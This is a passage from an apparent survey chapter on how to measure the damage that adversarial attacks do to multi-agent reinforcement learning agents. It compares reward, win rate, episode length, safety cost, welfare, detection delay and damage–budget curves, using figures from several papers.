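Testing agents on clean inputs can reveal the damage from an attack during training, but not the damage from an attack on agents that have stopped learning, so the two kinds of experiment need separate treatment.

Some studies of training still use distance measures because there is a single right answer to measure from. Examples include the Cournot simulations and work on federated learning, in which many agents explore separate copies of the same environment and send summaries of what they find to a central server. In *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026), a fraction ε of the agents, always less than half, can send the server anything. The agents try to estimate Q*, the best long-run reward obtainable after each action in each situation. Q* is the same for all honest agents because they face the same problem and don't compete.

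The damage is the largest error in the estimate of Q*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Maity and Mitra prove that their algorithm keeps it below

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda N T}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\lambda T}}$$

where N is the number of agents, T the number of observations each one makes, and λ how often the rarest combination of situation and action comes up. With 100 agents, a million observations each, λ = 0.01 and a tenth of the agents corrupt, both terms equal 0.001. Quadrupling the number of agents halves the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid a corruption term of this kind, although it shrinks as each agent gathers more data.

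This distance puts a limit on lost utility, which equilibrium shift in a market does not. By a standard argument, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) in long-run reward, where e is the largest error in those estimates and γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step's reward relative to this one's. With e = 0.002 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.04. The actual loss may be zero. For example, if two actions are worth 5 and 3 and each estimate is off by 0.9, the agent still chooses the better one.

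The other experiments in this section attack agents that have already been trained, apart from a few tests in which the victims train again.

### Reward and win rate

Episode reward is the usual measure, and it is the closest to the utility loss defined earlier. Its weakness is that the designers of a task choose what to reward, and they often reward progress as well as success. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, report reward and win rate side by side. Their attack picks one agent at each step and alters its observations so that it takes a harmful action. The table gives their results for four StarCraft battles:

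| Battle | Reward, no attack | Reward, attack | Wins, no attack | Wins, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 20 | 9.02 | 100% | 0% |
| 8m | 20 | 9.57 | 100% | 0% |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 | 13.21 | 100% | 22% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 19.24 | 13.87 | 94% | 28% |

In the third battle, the team loses 34 percent of its reward but 78 percent of its wins, so reward greatly understates the damage if only victory matters. In the first battle, three attacks leave the team with rewards of 9.02, 9.36 and 10.34, but it wins no games under any of them. Once the win rate reaches zero, it can't be used to tell a narrow defeat from a heavy one. Two of the tasks that Chen and colleagues use have no wins to count, because agents move towards landmarks, and only reward is available.

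The measured damage also depends on how researchers average the rewards. Andam and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes so that a few odd results don't distort the figure. This is sensible for comparing attacks, but it can hide rare, severe losses. Suppose 50 episodes would each earn the same reward, and an attack reduces it to zero in 10 of them without affecting the rest. The ordinary mean falls by 20 percent, while the interquartile mean doesn't change.

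A win rate of 90 percent also says nothing about who or what stood in the way of the other 10. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study attackers that take no part in the victims' task and merely share their surroundings, like other cars on a road. They report these win rates for the victims:

| Scenario | No attack | Attack | Fall in percentage points |
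|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 1m | 100% | 4% | 96 |
| StarCraft, 1c_vs_30zg | 100% | 10% | 90 |
| StarCraft, 8m | 95% | 8% | 87 |
| StarCraft, MMM | 96% | 0% | 96 |
| Driving, highway | 100% | 12% | 88 |
| Driving, intersection | 72% | 28% | 44 |

Neither driving scenario fits the claim in the paper's text that the attack cuts win rates from at least 95 percent to at most 10 percent in every scenario. The attack is still highly effective on the highway, but at the intersection the victim already failed in 28 percent of runs without it, and the win rate falls by half as much.

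Peng and colleagues reward their attackers both for harming the victims and for delaying them, but the win rate doesn't distinguish harm from delay. In the 1c_vs_30zg battle, the victim has to eliminate thirty enemies within a limited number of steps. It scores a win if it finishes on the last permitted step and a loss if it needs one more.

### Tasks completed late

Andam and colleagues argue that researchers too often overlook episode length. An attacker with limited access may be unable to stop a team altogether, but it can still make the team slower, which costs energy and computing time. They illustrate this with a foraging game, in which three or four agents collect food on a grid. The attack adds small errors to what the agents observe, chosen so that their views of the grid no longer agree. The table shows the percentage change in episode length for four of the ten versions of the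 game, by the largest error allowed in any observed number:

| Version of the game | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grid, agents see everything | +6 | +76 | +193 | +286 |
| 8×8 grid, agents see everything, all must act together | +11 | +189 | +227 | +227 |
| 8×8 grid, agents see two squares, all must act together | +10 | +152 | +171 | +171 |
| 10×10 grid, agents see one square | −6 | +8 | +17 | +23 |

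The largest of the 60 results, an increase of 286 percent, comes from the largest error and means that an episode takes nearly four times as long. Across all ten versions, the median increase is about 8 percent at an error of 0.1, 43 percent at 0.25 and 98 percent at 0.75.

In the second and third rows, the increase in episode length is exactly the same for the two largest errors, probably because the game ends after a fixed number of steps. Once every episode runs to the limit, a stronger attack can't make it any longer. The agents in those rows would then have failed to finish the task, and the percentage would depend on where the designers set the limit. If they had allowed twice as many steps, a team that never finished would show an increase of 442 percent instead of 171. Results on episode length should therefore include the completion rate.

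A shorter episode isn't always good news, either. In a battle, a team that the enemy wipes out quickly has a short episode.

Delay can also occur without any failure. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, attack the messages that one agent receives from its teammates. One of their tasks is a traffic junction, where vehicles must cross without colliding. The team's reward is

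$$R = -10c - 0.01t$$

Here c is the number of collisions, and t is the total number of steps that all vehicles spend at the junction. When agents have learned their own simple signals, a small junction has no collisions with or without the attack, so counting only collisions would show no damage. But the most damaging attack lowers the reward from −1.85 to −2.25. By the formula, total vehicle time rises from 185 steps to 225, or 22 percent.

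The formula can also hide delay, because one collision lowers the reward as much as 1,000 steps of waiting. When the agents share their full observations instead of learned signals, one attack lowers the reward from −1.33 to −18.30. Collisions account for 16.4 of the final figure, and the rest implies about 190 steps of vehicle time, compared with about 123 before the attack. Vehicle time therefore rises by roughly half, but this accounts for only a small part of the fall in reward.

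Standen and colleagues also interpret lower rewards as delay in a hunting task, where three predators chase six prey. The reward has no term for time. A successful catch adds 10, and each agent that tries and fails subtracts 0.5. In one version, the predators catch about 4.1 prey with or without the attack, but their reward falls from 35.5 to 29.7. By this formula, failed attempts rise from about 10 to 22. The extra attempts are wasted effort, but they may or may not take extra time.

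An attack may even improve a team's results. In a navigation task, one attack on a quarter of the steps raised the reward from 0.68 to 1.36, and the average number of agents reaching the goal from 1.85 to 2.41 out of three. According to Standen and colleagues, such gains occur because the team had settled on a mediocre way of doing the task (a local optimum) and the attack pushed it towards a better one. A reward that doesn't fall is weak evidence that a team withstands attacks, because a poorly trained team has less reward to lose.

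### Safety limits

Reward can also stay high while a system becomes dangerous. In safe reinforcement learning, agents earn reward for the task and incur a separate cost for doing something unsafe, and they are trained to keep that cost below a limit. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attack teams trained this way. Their attack searches for actions that would raise the safety cost even if the unaffected agents did their best to compensate, then alters the compromised agents' observations to induce those actions.

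In one task, six agents control simulated robotic hands that turn an object. The table gives the results for four training methods when the attack that targets safety cost compromises three of the six agents:

| Training method | Reward, no attack | Reward, attack | Safety cost, no attack | Safety cost, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 537.6 | 66.1 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 | 626.6 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
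| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 634.9 | 7.2 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 552.4 | 26.9 | 46.8 |

Average reward is slightly higher under attack in every row, although the differences are small compared with the spread between episodes. Safety limits can restrict how well a team performs its task, so breaking them doesn't necessarily reduce performance. An operator who monitored only the reward would conclude that nothing was wrong.

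Random errors in the observations affected the MAPPO-Lag team differently, reducing its reward to 597.4 while its safety cost stayed at zero. Measured by lost reward, the random errors look worse than the deliberate attack, but only the attack raised the safety cost. The contrast is weaker for MACPO, where random errors raised the safety cost to 128.8, almost as much as the attack did.

The percentage increase in cost is undefined for MAPPO-Lag, whose baseline cost is zero. The total cost also combines all the agents, although each has its own limit. If two agents each have a limit of 10, costs of 10 and 10 give the same total as costs of 20 and 0, but only the second pair breaks a limit. Similarly, one serious breach and many trivial ones can add up to the same total over an episode. Reporting the share of episodes in which any agent exceeded its limit, along with the largest excess, would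 address most of these problems.

### Scores that combine several measures

With so many partial measures, a single combined score is tempting. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WMAttack*, use one in a study of single agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. The score for an attack is

$$U = D + 0.25F - 0.15\ln(1+T) - 0.05V$$

Here D is the loss of reward, F is the share of decisions in which the attack changes the agent's action, T is the time the computer needs to evaluate the attack, and V is the variability of the reward under attack. The loss of reward is

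$$D = \frac{J_{clean} - J_{attack}}{|J_{clean}| + 1}$$

where J is the average reward per episode. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it makes the result depend on the size of the reward. An agent that loses everything scores 0.33 if its clean reward was 0.5 and 0.98 if it was 50. The same game could give either figure, since recording its rewards in hundredths of a point turns 0.5 into 50.

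The mean of D also depends heavily on one game. Over 26 Atari games, the attacks the method found have a mean D of 1.03. D is 7.15 in Private Eye, and without that game the mean is 0.79. The median over all 26 games is 0.81, which describes a typical game much better than the mean does.

The weights can reverse the ranking of attacks by lost reward. The agent IRIS loses more reward on one set of tasks (D = 0.550) than the agent DreamerV2 does on another (D = 0.397), yet the attacks on IRIS receive the lower score (−0.214 against 0.046). Guo and colleagues attribute this to the long running time of IRIS. A tenfold increase in running time lowers the score by about 0.35, roughly as much as a third of a typical agent's reward, so the same attack would look more harmful on a faster computer.

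Guo and colleagues designed the score to guide a search for strong attacks with limited computing resources. A penalty on running time makes sense for that purpose, but not for measuring harm to the victim. The penalty on variability has a similar problem, because a searcher prefers predictable results but an unpredictable attack may harm the victim more.

The term for changed actions is doubtful even as a sign of harm. An attack that changed every action without reducing the reward would gain 0.25 from this term, as much as an attack that changed no actions would gain from a D of 0.25. Some real attacks come close to this. In the Atari game Freeway, the best attack that Guo and colleagues found changed 52 percent of the agent's actions without reducing its reward. At the larger of the two junctions that Standen and colleagues study, one attack changed the victim's action in every attacked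 step but lowered the reward only from −28.2 to about −29. Another changed it in 99 percent of attacked steps, caused 18 collisions per episode and lowered the reward to −218. The harm depends on whether the action changes at a moment when stopping instead of going makes a difference.

### Recovery

Robustness is how little performance falls during an attack, and recovery is how far and how fast it returns afterwards. Total performance over a whole episode combines the two. After a ten-step attack ends, foraging agents can walk back to the food, but a team that has lost soldiers in a battle cannot get them back. Chen and colleagues and Standen and colleagues both vary the share of steps they attack, which shows how damage depends on the amount of interference. To measure recovery, they would have to stop the attack partway through an episode and record performance over the remaining steps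 separately.

Recovery can also mean learning to cope with an attack that continues. Peng and colleagues retrained one StarCraft team against a fixed set of attackers:

| Win rate | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers present | 0% | 80% |
| Attackers absent | 95% | 35% |

In the first row, retraining restores 84 percent of the win rate lost to the attack, but the retrained team loses most of its games when nobody attacks. If attackers are present in a share q of games, the retrained team wins 0.8q + 0.35(1 − q) of them, and the original team wins 0.95(1 − q). Retraining therefore raises the overall win rate only if q is above 0.43. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the table's caption and the paper's text name different battles. Peng and colleagues also report that the victims' learning had not settled during retraining, so a different stopping point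 might have given different win rates.

A recovery against known attackers may not last. In a simpler battle, Peng and colleagues used an existing defence called PATROL, which trains the victim against an expected attacker. The victim then won 82 percent of games under attack. After they retrained the attackers and changed their number, it won 38 percent.

Chen and colleagues found a similar drop in performance in unattacked games when they trained teams against a variety of simulated attackers. In the 27m_vs_30m battle, the team trained this way won 84 percent of unattacked games, compared with 94 percent for the ordinary team. Under the attack tested, it won 29 percent, compared with 28 percent. This training may help more against attacks closer to the simulated ones, so the result is a poor basis for dismissing it in general.

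### When team reward stands in for welfare

Chen et al. and Zhu et al. both give the whole team a single reward. If the agents have no other interests, a fall in that reward is a loss for each agent and for the team, and there are no individual shares to compare. Team reward is then a fair measure of social welfare, except for anything the designers left out of the reward.

The victims' results stop being a measure of the whole group's welfare when agents' interests differ. On the highway that Peng and colleagues simulate, three victims and three attackers share the road with two other vehicles. The win rate covers only the victims, so a crash that harmed one of the other two vehicles and spared the victims would not count. In the StarCraft battles where both sides are learning or programmed agents, the opponents win every game the victims lose, so adding up everyone's results would show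 no damage even when the victims' own results showed a great deal. In the ten-firm market, poisoning can even raise joint profit while it ruins the victim.

When agents share a limited resource, total reward can also miss the damage from an attack. Suppose ten agents fish from a stock that can supply 10 fish per round indefinitely, and each agent takes one. An attack makes them take 40 per round in total, and after five rounds the stock is gone. Over 20 rounds, the agents catch 200 fish either way, so efficiency, measured as total reward, doesn't change. But sustainability, measured as the average round in which a fish is caught, falls from 10.5 to 3. Over 100 rounds, the total catch would be 1,000 fish without the attack and 200 with it.

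An attack can also make the catch less equal without changing its total or timing. If it led one agent to catch all 200 fish, the other nine would have nothing. An experiment on agents with separate interests therefore has to record each agent's reward in each round, because a team total doesn't show the shares or the timing.

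## Trade-offs between the measures

Measures can disagree about an attack that has already happened, such as one that ruins a single firm but raises joint profit. An evaluator can describe that attack correctly by reporting both figures. The system's designer faces a trade-off in the strict sense, because a setting that reduces one kind of damage may increase another. Learning more slowly to resist corrupted payoffs is one example.

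### Two attacks on a network

In a graphical coordination game, agents on a network each choose between two options, x and y, such as two messaging apps, and gain by matching their neighbours. Two neighbours who both choose y earn 1 each, two who both choose x earn 1 + s each, and two who differ earn nothing from each other. Agents therefore earn more if everyone chooses x than if everyone chooses y.

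*A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games* (Paarporn, Alizadeh and Marden, 2019) studies an operator who programs the agents and can make them value x at 1 + g instead of 1 + s. The agents take turns updating their choices and nearly always pick what looks best given their neighbours' choices. In the long run, they settle where the total perceived value of their matches is highest.

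In a broad attack, the attacker gives every agent one fake neighbour that always plays x or always plays y. Take three agents in a line, with s = 0.25. The attacker attaches an x-fake to agent 1 and y-fakes to agents 2 and 3. Counting each matching pair once, and each match with a fake once, gives these totals:

| Choices of agents 1, 2, 3 | Perceived value | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| x, x, x | 3 + 3g | 5 |
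| x, x, y | 3 + 2g | 2.5 |
| x, y, y | 4 + g | 2 |
| y, y, y | 4 | 4 |

If the operator uses the true value, g = 0.25, the agents settle at x, y, y and lose 60 percent of the possible welfare. The attack does more harm by splitting the network than it would by moving everyone to y. If g is above 0.5, all three agents choose x and the attack fails.

In a focused attack, the attacker takes over some of the agents and fixes their choices. Suppose a free agent has three neighbours, one fixed at x and two at y. Welfare is 4 if the agent chooses y and 2.5 if it chooses x, but it chooses x if g is 1 or more. Exaggerating the value of x therefore protects the line of three but harms this agent.

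Paarporn and colleagues measure both risks as the share of achievable welfare that the agents miss:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{welfare at the worst long-run outcome}}{\text{highest achievable welfare}}$$

They then take the worst case over all connected networks and all attacks of each type. For broad attacks the result is

$$R_b(g) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{k}{(k+1)(1+s)} & \text{if } \dfrac{k-1}{k} < g \le \dfrac{k}{k+1},\; k = 1, 2, \dots \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{1}{1+s} & \text{if } 1 \le g \le \dfrac{3}{2} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } g > \dfrac{3}{2} \end{cases}$$

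For focused attacks it is

$$R_f(g) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{1+g}{1+s} & \text{if } g < s \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{1+s}{1+g} & \text{if } g \ge s \end{cases}$$

With s = 0.25, the operator can choose among these pairs of risks:

| Perceived advantage g | Focused risk | Broad risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 (the true value) | 0 | 0.60 |
| Just above 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Just above 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
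| 1.00 | 0.375 | 0.20 |
| Just above 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Undervaluing x never helps. From the true value upwards, every reduction in broad risk increases focused risk. An operator who accepts a focused risk of at most r can set g no higher than (1 + s)/(1 − r) − 1. With r = 0.2, this limit is 0.56, so the broad risk can't fall below 0.47.

Broad risk, however, compares welfare with what the network could achieve if nobody attacked, while focused risk compares it with the best the free agents can do once the attacker has fixed the others. An attack can therefore do damage even when the focused risk is zero. In the example with three fixed neighbours, the focused risk at g = 0.25 is zero, although welfare has fallen from 7.5 to 4. The focused baseline still makes sense for comparing designs, because fixing all but one agent of a long line at alternating options destroys almost all the line's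 welfare whatever the operator does.

An operator can do better by drawing g at random if the attacker must choose an attack before seeing the draw. If g is 0.25 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, the formulas that Paarporn and colleagues derive for random choices give a worst expected focused risk of 0.25 and a worst expected broad risk of 0.20. Always using g = 1 gives the same broad risk but a higher focused risk of 0.375. The mixture does not increase the broad risk because the attack that does the most damage at g = 0.25 is harmless at g = 1. An attacker who saw the draw first could raise the broad risk to 0.33.

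### Welfare that depends on restraint

Outcomes with high welfare often give some player a reason to deviate. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes this trade-off with an exploitability–welfare frontier. Under a plan, a trusted device draws a joint action and each player carries out its part. The plan's exploitability is the most that any single player could gain by ignoring the device and always playing one fixed action. This is the largest single gain, whereas the measure used for the ten firms sums the gains. The frontier gives the highest welfare W that any plan can reach with exploitability of at most ε.

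Their version of Pigou's network has three drivers. The slow route always gives a driver 0.25, and the fast route gives 1.5 − 0.5n when n drivers use it. Welfare is highest, at 1.5, when one driver takes the fast route, but either of the others could then double its utility by joining. If the device picks the lucky driver at random, each driver earns 0.5 on average and would earn 0.67 by always going fast, a gain of 1/6. If the device sends two drivers down the fast route instead, welfare is 1.25, and a driver who always went fast would lose 1/12. Sending one driver a third of the time and two drivers otherwise exactly removes the temptation, and welfare is then 4/3. Between these points the frontier is

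$$W(\varepsilon) = \frac{4}{3} + \varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le \varepsilon \le \frac{1}{6}$$

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Both earn 5/6 if both swerve. If only one swerves, it earns 2/3 and the other earns 1. If neither does, both get nothing. The frontier is flat, because having exactly one driver swerve is an equilibrium and already gives the highest total, 5/3. The payoffs of these games and of the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma lead to the following figures:

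| Game | Welfare at ε = 0 | Highest welfare | ε needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Pigou's network | 1.33 | 1.50 | 0.17 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

Liu and colleagues prove that the frontier never falls and never gets steeper as ε grows, so the first increases in tolerance raise welfare the most. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an ε of 0.1 raises welfare from 0.4 to 1.0. The device uses a fair coin toss to decide which player cooperates and which defects.

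ε matters for attacks because it measures what a player can gain by deviating. At full cooperation, a player who defects gains 0.4 and its partner loses all of its 0.6. The frontier describes the best available plan, which learners may not find. Two independent learners in Chicken could settle at the equilibrium where each swerves 80 percent of the time. Neither could gain by changing its strategy, but welfare would be only 1.6.

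### What detection costs

In *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán (2025) consider players who repeatedly follow a device's recommended actions, as drivers follow a map service. At some point an attacker changes the distribution of recommendations to hurt one player. The victim sees only its own utility and has to decide when to raise an alarm.

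It keeps a running score. After each round it adds the logarithm of how much likelier the observed utility U_t would be under attack than in normal play, and resets the score to zero if it turns negative:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{\tau(U_t)}{\pi(U_t)}\right)$$

Here π is the normal distribution of the victim's utility and τ its distribution under attack. The victim raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold. (The full detector adds further checks for stronger attacks.) A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. If false alarms come on average once every γ rounds, the delay is roughly

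$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

where D measures how far τ differs from π. Kazari and colleagues show that an attacker does the most damage for a given D by tilting the distribution smoothly towards low utilities.

The test uses a version of Chicken with three actions, where each player normally earns 6.08 per round. The attacker takes 0.5 per round from the victim. At a false-alarm rate of one in 50,000 rounds, the victim needs about 500 rounds to notice the attack and loses slightly less than 250 in total, or 8 percent of what it would have earned in that time.

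A gentler attack can cost more. For small attacks D shrinks with the square of the loss per round, so halving that loss quadruples the delay and doubles the total. In this game the formula gives roughly the following, and slightly overstates the simulated result for a loss of 0.5:

| Loss per round | Rounds until detection | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 15,000 | 1,500 |

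Only the length of the game limits the total loss from a small attack that goes undetected. Kazari and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker wants to cause a minimum loss per round, and advise choosing that minimum based on the length of the game. Over 500 rounds, an attack that causes a loss of less than 0.5 per round can't cause a total loss of more than 250, even if it is never detected. Over 10,000 rounds, an attack that causes a loss of about 0.12 per round could cause a total loss of about 1,200 before it is detected.

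Making false alarms rarer causes a comparatively small loss. Reducing them from one in 5,000 rounds to one in 50,000 delays detection by about another 130 rounds, so the victim loses 64 more in an attack that takes 0.5 per round. If each false alarm causes a loss of 1,000, the change prevents about 18,000 in losses over 100,000 rounds without an attack.

Kazari and colleagues also simulate traffic in Sioux Falls, with 528 players who each send goods between two of 24 nodes and choose among five routes. Nobody can compute an exact equilibrium over 5^528 outcomes, so the recommendations come from a learning algorithm and are only approximately stable. Kazari and colleagues report that the detector still limits the victim's loss. The tests cover only fairly frequent false alarms and don't show the predicted logarithmic growth of the delay. The theoretical guarantee for the detector covers only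 smoothly tilted attacks, and an attacker who knows the detector may do more damage with another kind.

A detector that protects one player's utility doesn't necessarily protect welfare, because a player who monitors only its own utility can't detect an attack that hurts others and leaves that utility unchanged. Monitoring only joint utility can also make harm to one player much harder to notice. In the three-action game, the attack takes 0.5 per round from the victim and gives the other player about 0.4, so joint utility falls by less than 1 percent.

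### Steering that helps

Some interference with learning is beneficial. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024), users can instruct their agents to pay other agents for particular actions. Without payments, both agents in the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma learn to defect, and each earns 1/3. If player 1's agent pays slightly more than 1/3 whenever player 2's agent cooperates, player 2's agent learns to cooperate while player 1's agent continues to defect. Welfare triples, and both users gain.

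An attacker could produce the same play by showing player 2's agent a bonus that nobody pays. Ignoring the tiny extra amount needed to tip the choice, the results are:

| | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Real payment | 1.67 | 0.33 | 2 |
| False bonus | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Player 2's agent switches completely from one action to the other under both the payment and the attack, which is the largest shift one agent can make in this game. Only player 2's own utility distinguishes the two cases, since equilibrium shift and welfare are the same in both.

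Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in two-player games, equilibria with payments leave both players at least as well off as they would be without payments, but people outside the game may lose. Suppose two bidders value an item at 10 and 8 in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. If they bid these values, the seller receives 8. They also show that when agents can pay each other, bidders may collude almost fully, which shrinks the seller's revenue towards zero. Total welfare remains 10, but nearly all of it goes to the bidders.

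### Scores that rise while welfare falls

An evaluator needs figures that the participants haven't distorted. In federated learning, many organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, and a central server scores the model on a limited set of tests. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) separates this reported score from welfare, which depends on how the model performs for the population it is meant to serve. When rewards depend on the score, participants can gain by training for the tests.

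The paper's "price of gaming" is the welfare lost when a given fraction of participants do this. Its "manipulability index" is the most that one participant can raise the score per unit of welfare lost. Suppose training for a public test raises the score from 90 to 94 percent, while accuracy in the population falls from 90 to 87 percent. The price of gaming is 3 points, and the training raises the score by 1.33 points per point of welfare lost. An evaluator who relied on the score would report a 4-point improvement.

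The index measures how tempting a trick is more than how much harm it does. A trick that raised the score by 4 and lowered welfare by only 0.1 would have a ratio of 40, though it would do far less damage.

The remedies also have drawbacks. Keeping some tests private makes them harder to game but tells honest participants less about their work. Kim and colleagues also derive thresholds for penalties, since penalties that are too weak leave harmful gaming profitable and overly strict ones discourage useful cooperation or drive participants away. They find these effects in simplified simulations and in one experiment on classifying images of clothing, so the thresholds for a real platform remain uncertain.

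### Plotting damage against attack budget

A single damage figure describes one attack of one size. A damage–budget curve shows, for a chosen measure m, the most damage that any attack with a total budget of B can do:

$$D_m(B) = \max_{\text{attacks with budget} \le B} \text{damage}_m$$

The ten-firm market gives an example. Suppose the firms know the slopes of their profits, adjust with a step size of 2 as before, and start at the equilibrium. The attacker displaces firm 1's best response by d, as before, and the alterations add up to a total budget of d²/1.1. For this type of attack, the largest shift and the largest lasting losses per round are:

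| Total budget | Equilibrium shift | Loss to the victim | Loss to each other firm | Loss of joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 3.80 | 2.74 | 0.59 | 2.68 |
| 14.5 | 7.59 | 5.62 | 1.16 | 5.38 |
| 58.2 | 15.19 | 11.77 | 2.27 | 10.81 |
| 233 | 30.37 | 13.39 | 4.34 | 21.84 |

No single attack produces all the values in a row. The victim loses most when d is positive, which makes it produce too little. The other firms' profits and the joint profit fall most when d is negative, which makes the victim produce too much. The victim's loss curve goes flat at a budget of about 74, when the firm stops producing and has no more profit to lose, but the loss of joint profit keeps growing. Another type of attack might do more damage with the same budget, so curves from one type of attack are only lower bounds on the greatest possible damage at each budget.

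Other curves jump suddenly. For example, when an attack multiplies profits, the market no longer settles once the factor passes 1.82. Someone who tested only a factor of 1.75, which falsifies profits by about 10 per firm per round, would conclude that the market could withstand such attacks.

### Choosing among designs

One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Removing every dominated design leaves the Pareto set, in which improving one measure worsens at least one other. In the coordination game with s = 0.25, the true value dominates g = 0.10 because it gives a lower focused risk and the same broad risk.

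The Pareto set depends on which designs are compared. Among fixed values of g, it includes g = 1, but if the operator can also draw g at random, the mixture of 0.25 and 1 dominates g = 1. The set also depends on the number of measures, because a design that is dominated on the existing measures may do better on an added one. With enough measures, the set may include nearly every design and no longer help the operator choose.

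A single weighted score always gives an answer, and it is a sound method when the measures share a unit and have known exchange rates. Kazari and colleagues add the loss from a false alarm to the utility lost before detection, which is reasonable because the same player bears both. Publishing the weights also lets critics check how much the choice depends on them, whereas a committee that picks from the Pareto set applies weights without stating them. Social welfare is itself a weighted score, with equal weight on every agent's utility.

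The case against is strongest when the weights have no such basis, as with the combined attack scores used in some simulations. A weighted sum can also exclude reasonable compromises. Suppose the operator of the coordination game minimises

$$w R_f + (1-w) R_b$$

over fixed values of g. If w is above 0.545, the best choice is g = 0.25, with a broad risk of 0.60 and no focused risk. If w is below 0.545, it is a g just above 1.5, with a focused risk of 0.50 and no broad risk. No weight selects anything in between, because each intermediate design lies above the straight line joining these two on a plot of the risks. A tiny change in w therefore reverses the whole design.

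Minimising the larger of the two risks avoids this. It gives a g just above 0.83, where both risks are about 0.32. Liu and colleagues use a weighted maximum of this kind to trace their frontier, adjusting the weight until exploitability meets a chosen limit.

An operator can also cap one risk and minimise the other. If broad risk must not exceed 0.40, the best fixed g is just above 0.67, which gives a focused risk of 0.25. Setting g to 0.25 two thirds of the time and to 1 otherwise meets the same limit with a focused risk of 0.125.
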